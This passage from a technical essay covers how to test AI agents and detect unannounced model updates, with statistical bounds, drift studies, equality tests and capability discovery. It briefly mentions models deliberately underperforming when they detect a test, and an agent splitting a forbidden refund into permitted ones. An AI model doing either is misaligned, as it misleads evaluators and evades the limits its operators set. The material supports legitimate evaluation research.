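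To allow for $e$ extra states, the tester has to go further. Larrauri and Bloem (2022), in *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions*, describe the usual construction. The tester brings the machine to each known state, enters every possible sequence of $e + 1$ inputs, and then enters further inputs that identify the state in which the machine has ended up. For the turnstile, this comes to $3 \times 2^e$ tests once the tester drops those that are only the beginning of a longer one. The bound on the states is also hard to justify for a black box, because, as Vaandrager and Melse point out, each additional yes/no variable in a program can double the number of states:

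| Additional yes/no variables | States, at most | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 192 |
| 3 | 16 | 49,152 |
| 4 | 32 | 3,221,225,472 |

For a specification with $n$ states and $d$ possible inputs, the number of tests is of the order of $n^2 d^{e+1}$. This grows only with the square of $n$, so a large old version is manageable. The exponential factor, $d^{e+1}$, comes from uncertainty about the new version. Larrauri and Bloem call the step that produces this factor unavoidable. The keypads illustrate why, since any sequence the tester leaves out might be the combination.

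An assessor could still use such a test suite on a small rule-based component, for instance a permission check with a handful of states, but not on the language model itself. Each different text in the context may amount to a different state, and each customer message is one of an enormous number of possible inputs, so the assessor has to work with a sample.

### What a clean sample is worth

Let $p$ be the probability that a randomly drawn input reveals a difference between the two versions. The chance that $N$ independent draws reveal none is $(1 - p)^N$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

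$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Medical researchers have long used both the exact limit and the approximation. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact limit for small trials in which no patient has had an adverse event. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends $3/N$ to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

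If 300 trials show no difference between two versions of an agent, the upper limit on the true rate of difference is 1%. With 3,000 trials, it is 0.1%. If the true rate were above the limit, a sample with no differences would occur less than 5% of the time. For an agent with random outputs, the assessor first has to choose a criterion, such as whether the right customer received the right amount, that ignores harmless variation. Otherwise two runs of the same version would count as different.

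A test of 520 prompts that finds no failures is good evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change the odds, using 520 because it is the size of a public set of harmful requests. If the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, finding no failures cuts the odds of the higher rate to about 7% of what they were. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the odds fall only to 77% of what they were.

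The limit also applies only to the population of inputs that the sample came from. Suppose the update makes the refund agent fail whenever a customer has no order number, and one customer in 1,000 has none. A sample of 300 conversations has a 74% chance of including no such customer. If the shop's confirmation emails later stop going out for a while, and one customer in 20 has no order number, the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 5%, although the agent has not changed since the test.

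An assessor can allow for such shifts by estimating their maximum size. If no kind of input becomes more than $r$ times as common as it was in the sampled population, the rate of differing behaviour can rise by at most a factor of $r$, and the limit becomes $3r/N$. In the example $r$ is 50, so even 3,000 clean trials would only have established a limit of 5%. For inputs that could not occur in the sampled population, such as messages in a language the shop did not yet serve, no finite $r$ exists, so the trials establish no limit.

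If an update causes a failure on only one input in a million, 3,000 trials have a 0.3% chance of including such an input. For a 95% chance, the assessor needs about 3 million trials. A shop that receives ten million messages a year should expect about ten failures. It can probably ignore them if each costs 50 euros, but not if one of them could expose every customer's payment details.

An assessor who has some idea of where to look can avoid most of this effort by choosing the inputs. Kaur gives the hypothetical case of a test that exposes an unsafe model 90% of the time and raises a false alarm for a safe one 10% of the time. Passing it once divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If each prompt instead exposes an unsafe model 0.1% of the time and raises a false alarm for a safe one 0.05% of the time, the same reduction takes about 4,400 clean prompts. In the shop, one or two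 requests without an order number would reveal the new requirement, however rare such requests are in the log, but someone must first think of trying them.

### From behaviour to capability

Observed success is the strongest evidence of capability. If the refund agent has found an order from a customer's name and a date, it can find that order under those conditions. That success does not by itself show that the agent can handle misspelled names or customers with dozens of orders. It also does not show that the agent succeeds often enough to be useful. An agent that succeeds once in 20 independent attempts may, at the 95% level, have a success rate as low as 0.26%. The assessor also has to check that the agent caused the outcome, since a colleague may have already paid the refund.

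Observed failure does not show that a capability is absent. The rule of three also applies to runs of failures, so an agent that fails 20 times in a row may still have a success rate of nearly 14%. It might also succeed with a different instruction, a larger budget or another harness. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, failed completely at a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game until researchers gave it a hand-built harness.

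Kaur argues that a clean result is almost no evidence about whether any procedure could get a model to produce a harmful output, no matter how many prompts the test contains. This is too strong if the assessor has reason to believe that a capable agent would succeed reasonably often. An agent with a 5% success rate would fail all of 60 independent attempts less than 5% of the time, so 60 failures are decent evidence that an agent's success rate under those conditions is below 5%. But the assessor needs grounds other than the failures for assuming how often a capable agent would succeed, and Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect a test.

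A single failure can refute a more specific claim. Suppose the claim is that a deterministic agent, given a certain instruction, can look up any order from a name and a date. If the agent receives that instruction and fails to find one order from its name and date, the claim is false. The agent may still be able to look up orders under narrower conditions, such as when no two customers share a name.

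The remaining inference, from unchanged behaviour to unchanged capability, fails even when the log is very long. Perhaps the new version, unlike the old one, can read a photograph of a receipt, but no customer has sent one. Perhaps it could also work out how to split a forbidden 300-euro refund into six permitted ones, but no one has asked for that. Both versions act identically on the requests that do arrive. Another year of the same requests would tighten the limit on how often the versions differ in ordinary use, but the shop still wouldn't know whether the new version can read photographs of receipts.

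### How far structure carries

People can trust a pocket calculator after trying it on a few sums because they know roughly how calculators work. An assessor who knows something about how an agent works can likewise generalise from a limited record of its behaviour. In the three-step example, suppose that the agent has no memory and responds only to its current percept. There are then 3^2 = 9 possible functions instead of 4.8 million. Only one of these is consistent with the run with percepts 0, 0, 1 and actions *a*, *a*, *b*, so the assessor can predict the agent's response to every history.

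However, the log does not establish that the agent has no memory, because the other 177,146 functions that fit it all use earlier percepts or the step number. The assessor needs an independent reason to assume this, such as having read the program. An update can also make the assumption false, since a developer may well add memory to an agent that had none.

For this reason, conformance testers state their assumptions as part of the guarantee. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) defines a test suite as complete only relative to a chosen set of machines, and that set can be defined by conditions other than a limit on the number of states. Vaandrager and Melse propose one such condition, that every state of the black box lies within $k$ inputs of a state the tester already knows how to reach, for some small $k$. They prove that several standard methods, including Vasilevskii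 and Chow's, already detect every fault in this much larger class of machines, though some newer methods do not always do so. For the turnstile, the 12 tests that allow for two extra states also cover machines with up to 11 states, if every state lies within two inputs of a known one.

This is an improvement, and the assumption is plausible for many programming mistakes. It does not help with the keypad, because the keypad's last state is five correct digits away from the start. Covering that state means setting $k$ to 5, which again requires the million sequences.

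Another common assumption is that behaviour is smooth, so an agent that handles two similar requests correctly will also handle one that falls between them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this from school mathematics problems. The researchers turned each problem into a template whose names and numbers could vary, generated about 100,000 versions of it, and gave them to three small language models. Each model answered every version many times, and its most frequent answer counted. In a problem about coloured balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7, while other fractions rarely caused failures. In another problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

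An assessor who relied on smoothness and tested a few other fractions would have concluded that gpt-oss-20b could solve the problem. But most of the failures involved a single value of a single variable, and Kim and colleagues used this pattern to reduce the number of tests. Their procedure starts with randomly chosen problems and makes the values that occur in failures more common in the next round. After several rounds, it draws a final sample from the adjusted distribution. It then estimates the failure rate under the original distribution by giving less weight to failures on problems it had made more likely. In the best case, this took 156 times fewer model runs than ordinary sampling for the same precision, while in another case the reduction was less than fourfold.

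This method distinguished between models that ordinary tests would rate as equally good. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%. In a sample of 1,000 problems, each model would probably fail once or not at all, which is too few failures to tell them apart.

The method can't adjust its sampling until it finds some failures, so if the first round contains none, it continues to sample at random. The researchers left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to study. After an update, a distribution adjusted to the old version's failures still concentrates on the values that used to cause trouble, but the new version may fail on others. The assessor therefore has to repeat the search for each version. The problems in this study also had a fixed form and known answers, unlike messages from customers.

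Even if an agent passes every test, an assessor may be able to learn from how close it came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each test query will produce the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the highest probabilities to the much larger number of queries the model will receive in use. The forecasts rely on signs of partial success, like those from a six-digit keypad that clicks after each correct digit, which a tester can open in at most 60 attempts, ten per digit. They also assume that past queries are representative of future ones, and the paper expresses the hope that this will hold for many kinds of risk. If an update introduces a behaviour that only one exact phrase triggers, other queries may be no more likely to produce it than before.

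The most useful structural knowledge is often knowledge of what an update changed. An assessor who has read the grid agent's code and knows that only the planner's depth has changed can skip the 60 nearer cells and test just the 160 that the deeper planner should add. The shop cannot narrow its tests this way when its provider retrains the model, because it may be told only a new version name.

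## Detecting that a model has been changed

A provider may also retrain or replace a model without changing its name. According to *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024), OpenAI had updated the model behind the name gpt-3.5-turbo twice by November 2023, and developers who used that name could not see the updates. They reached the model through an API, an interface that accepts text from a customer's software and returns the model's output. Anyone in their position, including the shop, must use the outputs to tell whether the model is still the one they assessed.

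### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

In the summer of 2023, many users suspected that GPT-4 had got worse since its release, but OpenAI denied it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks and found both large improvements and large declines. Many readers took the paper as proof of a decline.

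One task was to say whether a number such as 17,077 is prime, with an instruction to think step by step. In the revised version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy on 1,000 such questions fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The June version did not reason step by step as instructed, and it labeled 98.7% of the numbers composite. Half of the numbers were composite, so giving that answer every time would score about 50%.

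Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that the tests showed changed behaviour, not lost capability. The first version of the paper they were answering used 500 numbers, all prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". A model that always answers "prime" gets full marks on the first set and none on the second without being able to test whether a number is prime.

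The revised paper included 500 composites and still found a large drop, but it used a different kind of composite. Narayanan and Kapoor had used products of two primes and left out every number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, of which more than half are even and about 95% have a factor below 30. In their transcripts, the March version rejects 16,450 because it is even and 9,175 because it is divisible by 5. The March version could probably recognise composites with small factors and called most of the others prime, which would explain why the two results seem to conflict. It scored only 59.6% without the instruction to reason. The instruction made almost no difference to the June version's score.

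In another task, the models had to solve 50 easy programming problems and return only the code. The share of GPT-4's unedited outputs that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version wrapped its code in triple quotation marks, probably so that it would display neatly, which made the program invalid. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first version of the paper never checked whether the code itself was correct. The revised paper reports that, with the extra text removed, the March version still passed 52% of the time and the June version passed 70%.

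In a later presentation, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that users needed slightly different prompts to elicit the same capability. The coding result supports them, although the fix there was to clean up the output rather than change the prompt. For prime numbers, they argued that none of the models had the capability in the first place. But a developer whose software ran the model's code directly had lost a working product, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of capability. For a fixed prompt $p$, the deployed function $f_p$ got worse at producing code that runs directly, although the underlying model got better at writing programs.

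An agent's score can also rise after its model is updated. Chen and colleagues tested an agent that searched Wikipedia to answer questions. With GPT-4 as its model, its rate of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. The harness expected each output in a certain format, and in at least one case the March version found the right answer but the harness could not read it. Part of the improvement may therefore have been in formatting.

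### Stating the test and recording a baseline

Whether a model has changed is a narrower question than whether it has got worse, and it has a standard statistical form. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set it up as a two-sample test. The assessor chooses a set of prompts. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the baseline version answers prompt $x$ with output $y$, and let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the same for the current version. The hypotheses are

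$$H_0: P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x) \text{ for every chosen prompt and output}$$
$$H_1: P(y \mid x) \neq Q(y \mid x) \text{ for at least one}$$

The assessor collects outputs from both versions and computes a test statistic, a number that tends to be larger the more the two samples differ. To estimate how large it gets by chance, the assessor can pool the outputs, split them at random into two groups, recompute the statistic and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a statistic at least as large as the original one. If the p-value is below a chosen level, often 5%, the assessor rejects $H_0$ and concludes that the model has changed.

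The test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. The chosen significance level sets the rate of false alarms. The test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real change, depends on the size of the change and the number of outputs. An assessor who ran a test at the 5% level every hour would expect 438 false alarms in a year in which nothing changed.

The baseline has to exist before the update, because the old version may disappear. In 2023 OpenAI kept old snapshots available for only a few months, as Narayanan and Kapoor noted. The assessor should save:

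- the exact text of every prompt, including the system prompt
- the sampling settings, such as temperature and maximum output length
- the provider, the version label it reports, and the date and time
- the complete outputs, with several repetitions of each prompt
- the token probabilities, if the provider offers them

Running the same version of a model more than once shows how much its answers vary without an update. On a survey of opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. To help readers judge how much of that was chance, Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Complete outputs also matter because a score may not show why a model failed, as happened with the quotation marks.

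### Regression tests on prompts

Software developers routinely keep a set of tests, each an input with a known correct output, and run them after every change. If a test that used to pass now fails, the change has introduced a regression. Ma and colleagues examined how well this practice works for language models. They had five OpenAI models, released within 18 months, label online comments and discussions as toxic or not, using two datasets and four prompts. They treated each of the ten pairs of models as a possible update.

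Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of update, prompt and dataset. On one dataset, updating gpt-3.5-turbo from the March 2023 version to the June 2023 version lowered accuracy with the simplest prompt from 76.7% to 67.1%, but raised accuracy with a prompt containing two worked examples from 73.3% to 77.4%. A developer who tested only one of these prompts would draw the wrong conclusion about the other. The prompt is part of what the assessor tests, so it needs its own version number.

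On average, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong in an update. In 87.9% of the updates that improved overall accuracy, at least one previously correct prediction failed. The usual software rule that a single failed test means a bug would therefore reject nearly every update. But an overall average is too coarse because it can hide where the regressions are concentrated. In one dataset, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the total.

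Ma and colleagues recommend testing groups of similar inputs, called slices, and raising an alarm when a slice's score drops by more than a set amount. The refund shop might have one slice for requests without an order number and another for requests from customers with several orders. It should run each request more than once to allow for random variation.

Regression tests need only the text of the outputs, but someone has to know the correct answers. Their advantage over the methods that follow is that a failure reveals a problem the shop cares about. They are less suited to detecting whether the model has changed, because an update can alter many outputs without changing the score.

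### Comparing samples of text

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, avoid the need for correct answers by measuring simple features of the text. The assessor has each version write thousands of short texts and computes a number for each, such as its word count. Let $F_{\text{old}}(x)$ be the share of the old version's texts with a value of at most $x$, and define $F_{\text{new}}(x)$ in the same way. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two:

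$$K = \max_x \left| F_{\text{old}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x) \right|$$

If 40% of the old texts and 55% of the new ones have at most 100 words, $K$ is at least 0.15. With 11,000 texts per sample, $K$ exceeds about 0.018 by chance alone in only 5% of cases.

Dima and colleagues generated fictional reviews, news stories and tweets with five older OpenAI models, then compared the texts by how predictable they were to another model. To check for false alarms, they split each model's texts into two halves and compared the halves. The test raised no false alarm for any of the five models, and it clearly separated each model from the next more capable one.

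They also studied mixtures of text from two models, which an assessor can end up with if an update arrives during collection. They drew pairs of samples in which one had a slightly larger share of text from the newer model. With 11,000 texts per sample, comparing word counts detected a difference of 3 percentage points in 97% of cases but never detected a difference of 2 points. With 22,000 texts per sample, it detected a difference of 2 points in 84% of cases.

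An assessor who doesn't know which feature will change can test several, but this raises the risk of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction lowers the level for each test to 0.5%, which keeps the overall risk at 5% or less. Dima and colleagues found that testing several features with this correction did nearly as well as testing word count, the best single feature.

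The method can also detect a new system prompt. The researchers had a Llama model write 3,000 book reviews, then added a line to its system prompt that called it the darkest and saddest model ever and told it to ignore this description. The average sentiment of the reviews, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.584 to 0.420. When the added line instead called the model the brightest and happiest ever, the average also fell, to 0.480. The test correctly detected both changes, but the new instruction could not have been inferred from the direction of the shift.

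Gao and colleagues compare whole outputs instead of one feature at a time. They choose a function $k$ that measures how similar two outputs are, and compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z, z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y, z)]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two outputs of the old version for the same prompt, and $z$ and $z'$ are two outputs of the new one. The result is zero if outputs from different versions are as similar, on average, as outputs from the same version. Suppose the old version answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time, the new one answers "yes" 60% of the time, and both otherwise answer "no". Let $k$ be 1 for matching answers and 0 for different ones. Two answers from the old version match with probability 0.82, two from the new version match with probability 0.52, and one from each match with probability 0.58. The MMD is 0.82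 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

Long outputs almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two outputs have the same token. In their simulations, the models wrote ten continuations of up to 50 tokens for each of 25 Wikipedia passages. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test's median power (the probability of detecting a change) was 77.4% across the changes they tried, which included watermarks and quantization (storing the weights with less precision). The test was much weaker at detecting the mildest form of quantization. It detected retraining on programming data more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even though the test passages were unrelated to programming.

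They then tested 31 endpoints, each of which is one model as served by one provider. All of them offered versions of Meta's Llama, whose weights are public. The outputs of 11 endpoints differed from those of the published weights, while false alarms alone would account for only one or two. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A closed model has no published weights to sample from, so the shop would have to use its own saved outputs as the reference.

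*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same statistic to an agent's choice of tools. The similarity function is 1 if two outputs come from the same prompt template and show the same choice, and 0 otherwise, which makes the statistic a squared distance between the two sets of choice frequencies. If the old refund agent looked up the order in 90% of conversations that began with a certain complaint and the new one does so in 60%, and both otherwise reply at once, the MMD is again 0.18. An agent's choice of tools is often more informative than the wording of its messages, but the statistic ignores what the agent passes to the tool.

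### Tracking token probabilities

All of these tests estimate probabilities from repeated draws, which is slow. If the probability of a token falls from 50% to 45%, an assessor who only counts tokens needs about 1,600 draws from each version to have an 80% chance of noticing. Some providers directly return the logarithms of the probabilities for the few most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on these numbers.

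The assessor sends a prompt consisting of the single letter "x", asks for one token of output and saves the log probabilities. They fluctuate slightly even if nothing has changed, because the provider processes requests in varying batches and on different machines. The assessor therefore repeats the request, averages the values for each token, and does the same later. If $\bar a_i$ is the average for token $i$ and $n$ is the number of different tokens in the two samples, the test statistic is

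$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \bar a_i^{\,\text{old}} - \bar a_i^{\,\text{new}} \right|$$

If a token is missing from a response, the assessor uses the lowest value in that response, since the token's true value cannot be higher. The assessor then calculates the p-value by shuffling the responses between the two groups.

To compare methods, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models. They trained some on 1 to 512 extra conversations and changed others by deleting weights or adding random noise. They measured each method's performance by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen changed model than to an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

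| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume one new response to each prompt every hour at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The uncertainty ranges of the first two AUC values overlap, so the clearest advantage of log probabilities over the algebra questions is their lower cost. Log probabilities were also much better at revealing the smallest changes, including a single step of ordinary retraining. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of retraining that changes the weights much less.

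The low price made a large field study possible. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints of 10 providers every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. They compared each run of 24 responses with the next. To limit false alarms, they flagged a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from 7 of the providers, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these changes, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be especially stable. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

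The 37 suspected changes are unconfirmed, though the strict threshold makes it unlikely that many are chance fluctuations. Some may not reflect a new model. On one endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. The rule could also miss a change that a provider introduces gradually over several weeks, because neighbouring runs of 24 responses would differ very little.

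The main limitation is that most endpoints don't return log probabilities. Of the 710 that responded to the researchers, only 164 (23%) did. Providers can also make the method more expensive, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models accessed through the gateway OpenRouter.

### A cheap test that needs only text

In February 2026 some of the same researchers described a method that works without log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts for which two tokens are tied for first place, which they call border inputs. A model gives every possible next token a score, and sampling turns the scores into probabilities. If only two tokens matter and their scores differ by $\delta$, then at temperature $T$ the first has the probability

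$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta / T}}$$

When two tokens tie, $\delta$ is 0 and $p$ is 50% at any temperature. Suppose an update raises $\delta$ to 0.01. At temperature 1, $p$ becomes 50.25%, a change too small to notice. At temperature 0.001, it becomes 99.995%, so the second token almost never appears. If $\delta$ had started at 1, the first token would already have had a probability of nearly 100% at the low temperature, and the same update would have had no visible effect. Low temperatures therefore make border inputs extremely sensitive to updates, but they make all other prompts useless for detecting them.

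Exact ties should hardly ever occur in theory, but rounding and fluctuations in the computation make them fairly common in practice. The procedure has four steps:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0, and keep those that produce more than one answer.
2. Choose five of these border inputs and record 50 answers to each as the baseline.
3. Later, collect three new answers to each.
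4. For each prompt, compare the frequencies of the answers in the two samples, and average the differences over the five prompts.

A simple test for a single prompt is to raise an alarm whenever a token appears in only one of the two samples, baseline or new. If two tokens are equally likely and an update eliminates one of them, this test misses the change only if all 50 baseline answers were the surviving token. But if nothing has changed, three new answers will all be the same 25% of the time and cause a false alarm. Collecting ten new answers reduces that rate to 0.2%. Using five prompts is a cheaper way to reduce false alarms, since all five are much less likely to lose a token by chance.

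This method reached an AUC of 0.90 on altered versions of nine small models, and hourly tests cost $2.20 a year. Model equality testing cost $67 a year to reach 0.88, even after the researchers adapted it to temperature 0. The cheaper method needs border inputs, which the researchers found for 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched. They could not use it on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the first token of the output was not visible.

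A 23-day trial on 53 endpoints found eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI had announced one of them in its public changelog, where it wrote that it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. This is better confirmation than the 2025 field study could offer, but it covers only one of the eight changes.

### How often two versions disagree

An alarm triggered by the letter "x" doesn't tell the shop whether its agent now treats customers differently. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple statistic for this purpose. Let $g_t(x)$ be the outcome that version $t$ chooses for request $x$, such as answering, declining to answer, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. The disagreement rate between consecutive versions is

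$$D = \Pr[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)]$$

for requests drawn from those the system receives in use. In practice, the assessor estimates it on a fixed regression set. Suppose the shop keeps 200 past requests and runs both versions on all of them, with these results:

| | New: refund | New: ask for details | New: pass to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: refund | 108 | 10 | 2 |
| Old: ask for details | 4 | 46 | 0 |
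| Old: pass to staff | 2 | 0 | 28 |

The versions disagree on 10 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 18 of the 200 requests, so $D$ is 9%. Comparing only the totals would have made the update look smaller, since refunds fell from 120 to 114, requests for details rose from 50 to 56, and the number of cases passed to staff stayed at 30. If the 200 requests are a random sample of the shop's traffic, the true rate is between about 5% and 13%, using the usual margin of error. If the shop chose them because they had caused trouble before, the 9% applies only to those requests.

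$D$ does not show whether the new outcomes are better, so someone has to read the 18 cases. They may find that the ten customers whom the agent now asks for details had given no order number. Many answers can change even when the overall score changes little. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy on a medical licensing exam fell by 4.2 percentage points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version therefore gave wrong answers to between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions that the earlier version had answered correctly, as a share of the whole exam, and corrected the earlier version's answers to at most 4%.

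The statistic also misses changes that leave the outcome category the same. If the new version refunds the wrong order in five of the 108 cases where both versions pay, those five count as agreement. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend also checking whether the answers are correct. The shop could also define outcomes more finely, for example as the order number and the amount paid.

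Random outputs can hide an update. Suppose the old version pays a certain request half the time. Single runs of the old and new versions will then disagree with probability 50%, whether the new version pays the request half the time, always or never. For such requests $D$ carries no information about the update, so the assessor has to run each version many times and compare how often each one pays. For the rest of the set, running the old version twice shows how much disagreement to expect by chance.

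### What follows from a positive or negative result

If a test with few false alarms gives a positive result, the shop can conclude that the model's outputs on the chosen prompts no longer follow the same distribution. The result does not identify the cause, which could be new weights, lower precision, a system prompt added by the provider or different hardware. It also does not show whether the model has become more or less capable. GPT-4's June version would have failed any test of equality with the March version, yet it solved more of the programming problems. The most sensitive tests can also detect changes too small for any customer to notice. An alarm is therefore a reason to test what the agent can do, but not yet evidence that the shop should go back to the old version.

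A negative result means that any change was probably too small for the test to detect, or did not affect the chosen prompts. How informative this is depends on the test's power and on the kind of change the shop is looking for. Full retraining adjusts weights that the model uses for every request, so one letter can reveal training on unrelated conversations. If a sensitive test finds nothing, the shop can be fairly confident that its provider has not fully retrained the model.

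This reasoning does not cover changes that affect only some requests. A provider might send difficult questions to a different model, or recognise the test prompts and keep answering them with the old one. Faults can also affect only some requests, as with the infrastructure errors at Anthropic in 2025, cited by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. An hourly test with a single prompt might have caught some of the bad responses, but a rule based on a lasting shift in the average could have missed them. The shop can reduce this risk by adding realistic refund requests to its test prompts, though no finite set covers every kind of request.

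Even if the model is proven to be the same, the agent may have changed, because its harness may be different or its memory may contain new material. An agent that has not changed at all may still have capabilities that the original assessment missed.

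## Describing an agent's capabilities by querying it

Saved outputs can show that a model has changed, but they are a poor record of what the agent could do before the change. A baseline should therefore also list the outcomes the agent can bring about and the conditions each one requires. For the refund agent, one entry might be that it can refund an order if the customer gives the order number. The shop can test a new version against this entry, and readers can see that it does not cover customers without an order number.

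### Preconditions and effects

Planning researchers have long used descriptions of this kind. STRIPS, a planning system from 1971, describes an action by its preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and its effects, which are the facts that the action makes true or false. All other facts stay as they were. Verma and colleagues apply this form to capabilities in their Zelda-like game, where the player, Link, wins by defeating Ganon, picking up the key and leaving through the door. They describe the capability of defeating Ganon as follows:

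| Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|
| The monster is alive | The monster is not alive |
| The monster is in cell 2 | The monster is not in cell 2 |
| The player is next to the monster | The player is not next to the monster |
| The player is in cell 1 | Cell 2 is empty |

The agent receives the colours of pixels and acts by pressing W, A, S, D or E. The terms in the table come from the user, who supplies a vocabulary of predicates (statements that are true or false in each state of the game) and a rule for checking each one. "Cell 1" and "cell 2" are placeholders, so the description covers every position on the grid.

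Even a small vocabulary allows too many descriptions to try one by one. A precondition can require a fact to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, and an effect can make the fact true, make it false or leave it unchanged. Two of these nine combinations are redundant because the effect sets the fact to the value the precondition already requires. That leaves seven for each pair of fact and action. An agent with two actions and a vocabulary of five facts therefore has 7^10, or about 282 million, possible descriptions.

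### Separating rival descriptions

*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) presents the agent interrogation algorithm, which narrows down these possibilities with few tests. The algorithm needs a vocabulary, the names of the agent's actions and a simulator. For each query, it selects a starting state and a plan, and the agent carries out the plan in the simulator. The response is the number of steps that worked and the state the agent ended up in.

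Suppose a delivery agent can load packages onto a truck, and the algorithm has yet to determine whether loading removes the package from its old location. The algorithm chooses a starting state with the truck and the package at the depot, and a one-step plan to load the package. Two descriptions of the agent make different predictions about whether the package will still count as being at the depot. The agent loads the package, and the algorithm discards the description that made the wrong prediction.

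To find such queries, the algorithm runs the two descriptions side by side and searches for a plan after which they predict different states or only one of them allows the next step. If the agent can't complete the plan, the cause may be a precondition that the algorithm has not yet considered. The algorithm therefore keeps both descriptions, looks for a state in which the failed action works, and varies the facts in that state one at a time to see which ones matter.

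The algorithm starts with an empty description and adds one fact at a time, as a precondition or an effect of one action. Each addition has three options, and rejecting one of them also rejects every fuller description that contains it. The work therefore grows with the number of facts times the number of actions, not with the number of possible descriptions. Verma and colleagues tested the algorithm on standard planning problems, including these:

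| Problem | Facts | Actions | Places to settle | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 30 | 17 |
| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 216 | 68 |
| Rovers | 82 | 9 | 1,476 | 370 |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 535 |

For Gripper, 17 queries were enough to pick out the right description from about 4.7 trillion.

However, these are descriptions of single actions, so an update that only deepened the grid agent's planner would leave them as they were.

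### Discovering capabilities in the Zelda game

The 2022 algorithm of Verma and colleagues describes what the agent achieves with its actions, and does not need a list of capabilities to start from. It has six steps:

1. The assessor gives the agent random tasks, each with a starting state and a target state, and records every state the agent passes through.
2. The algorithm translates these states into the user's vocabulary and drops repetitions. If Link merely turns to face another way, for example, nothing changes in the translation, because the vocabulary has no term for direction.
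3. Each remaining change becomes a candidate capability, with the facts that changed as its provisional effects. The algorithm replaces the particular objects with placeholders and merges candidates that then match.
4. For each fact in each candidate, the algorithm takes two rival descriptions and uses the agent interrogation algorithm to find a starting state and a sequence of capabilities for which they predict different results.
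5. It converts this sequence into waypoints, which are states of the game for the agent to reach in order. The agent has no command called "defeat Ganon", and the keystrokes it needs differ from one state to the next.
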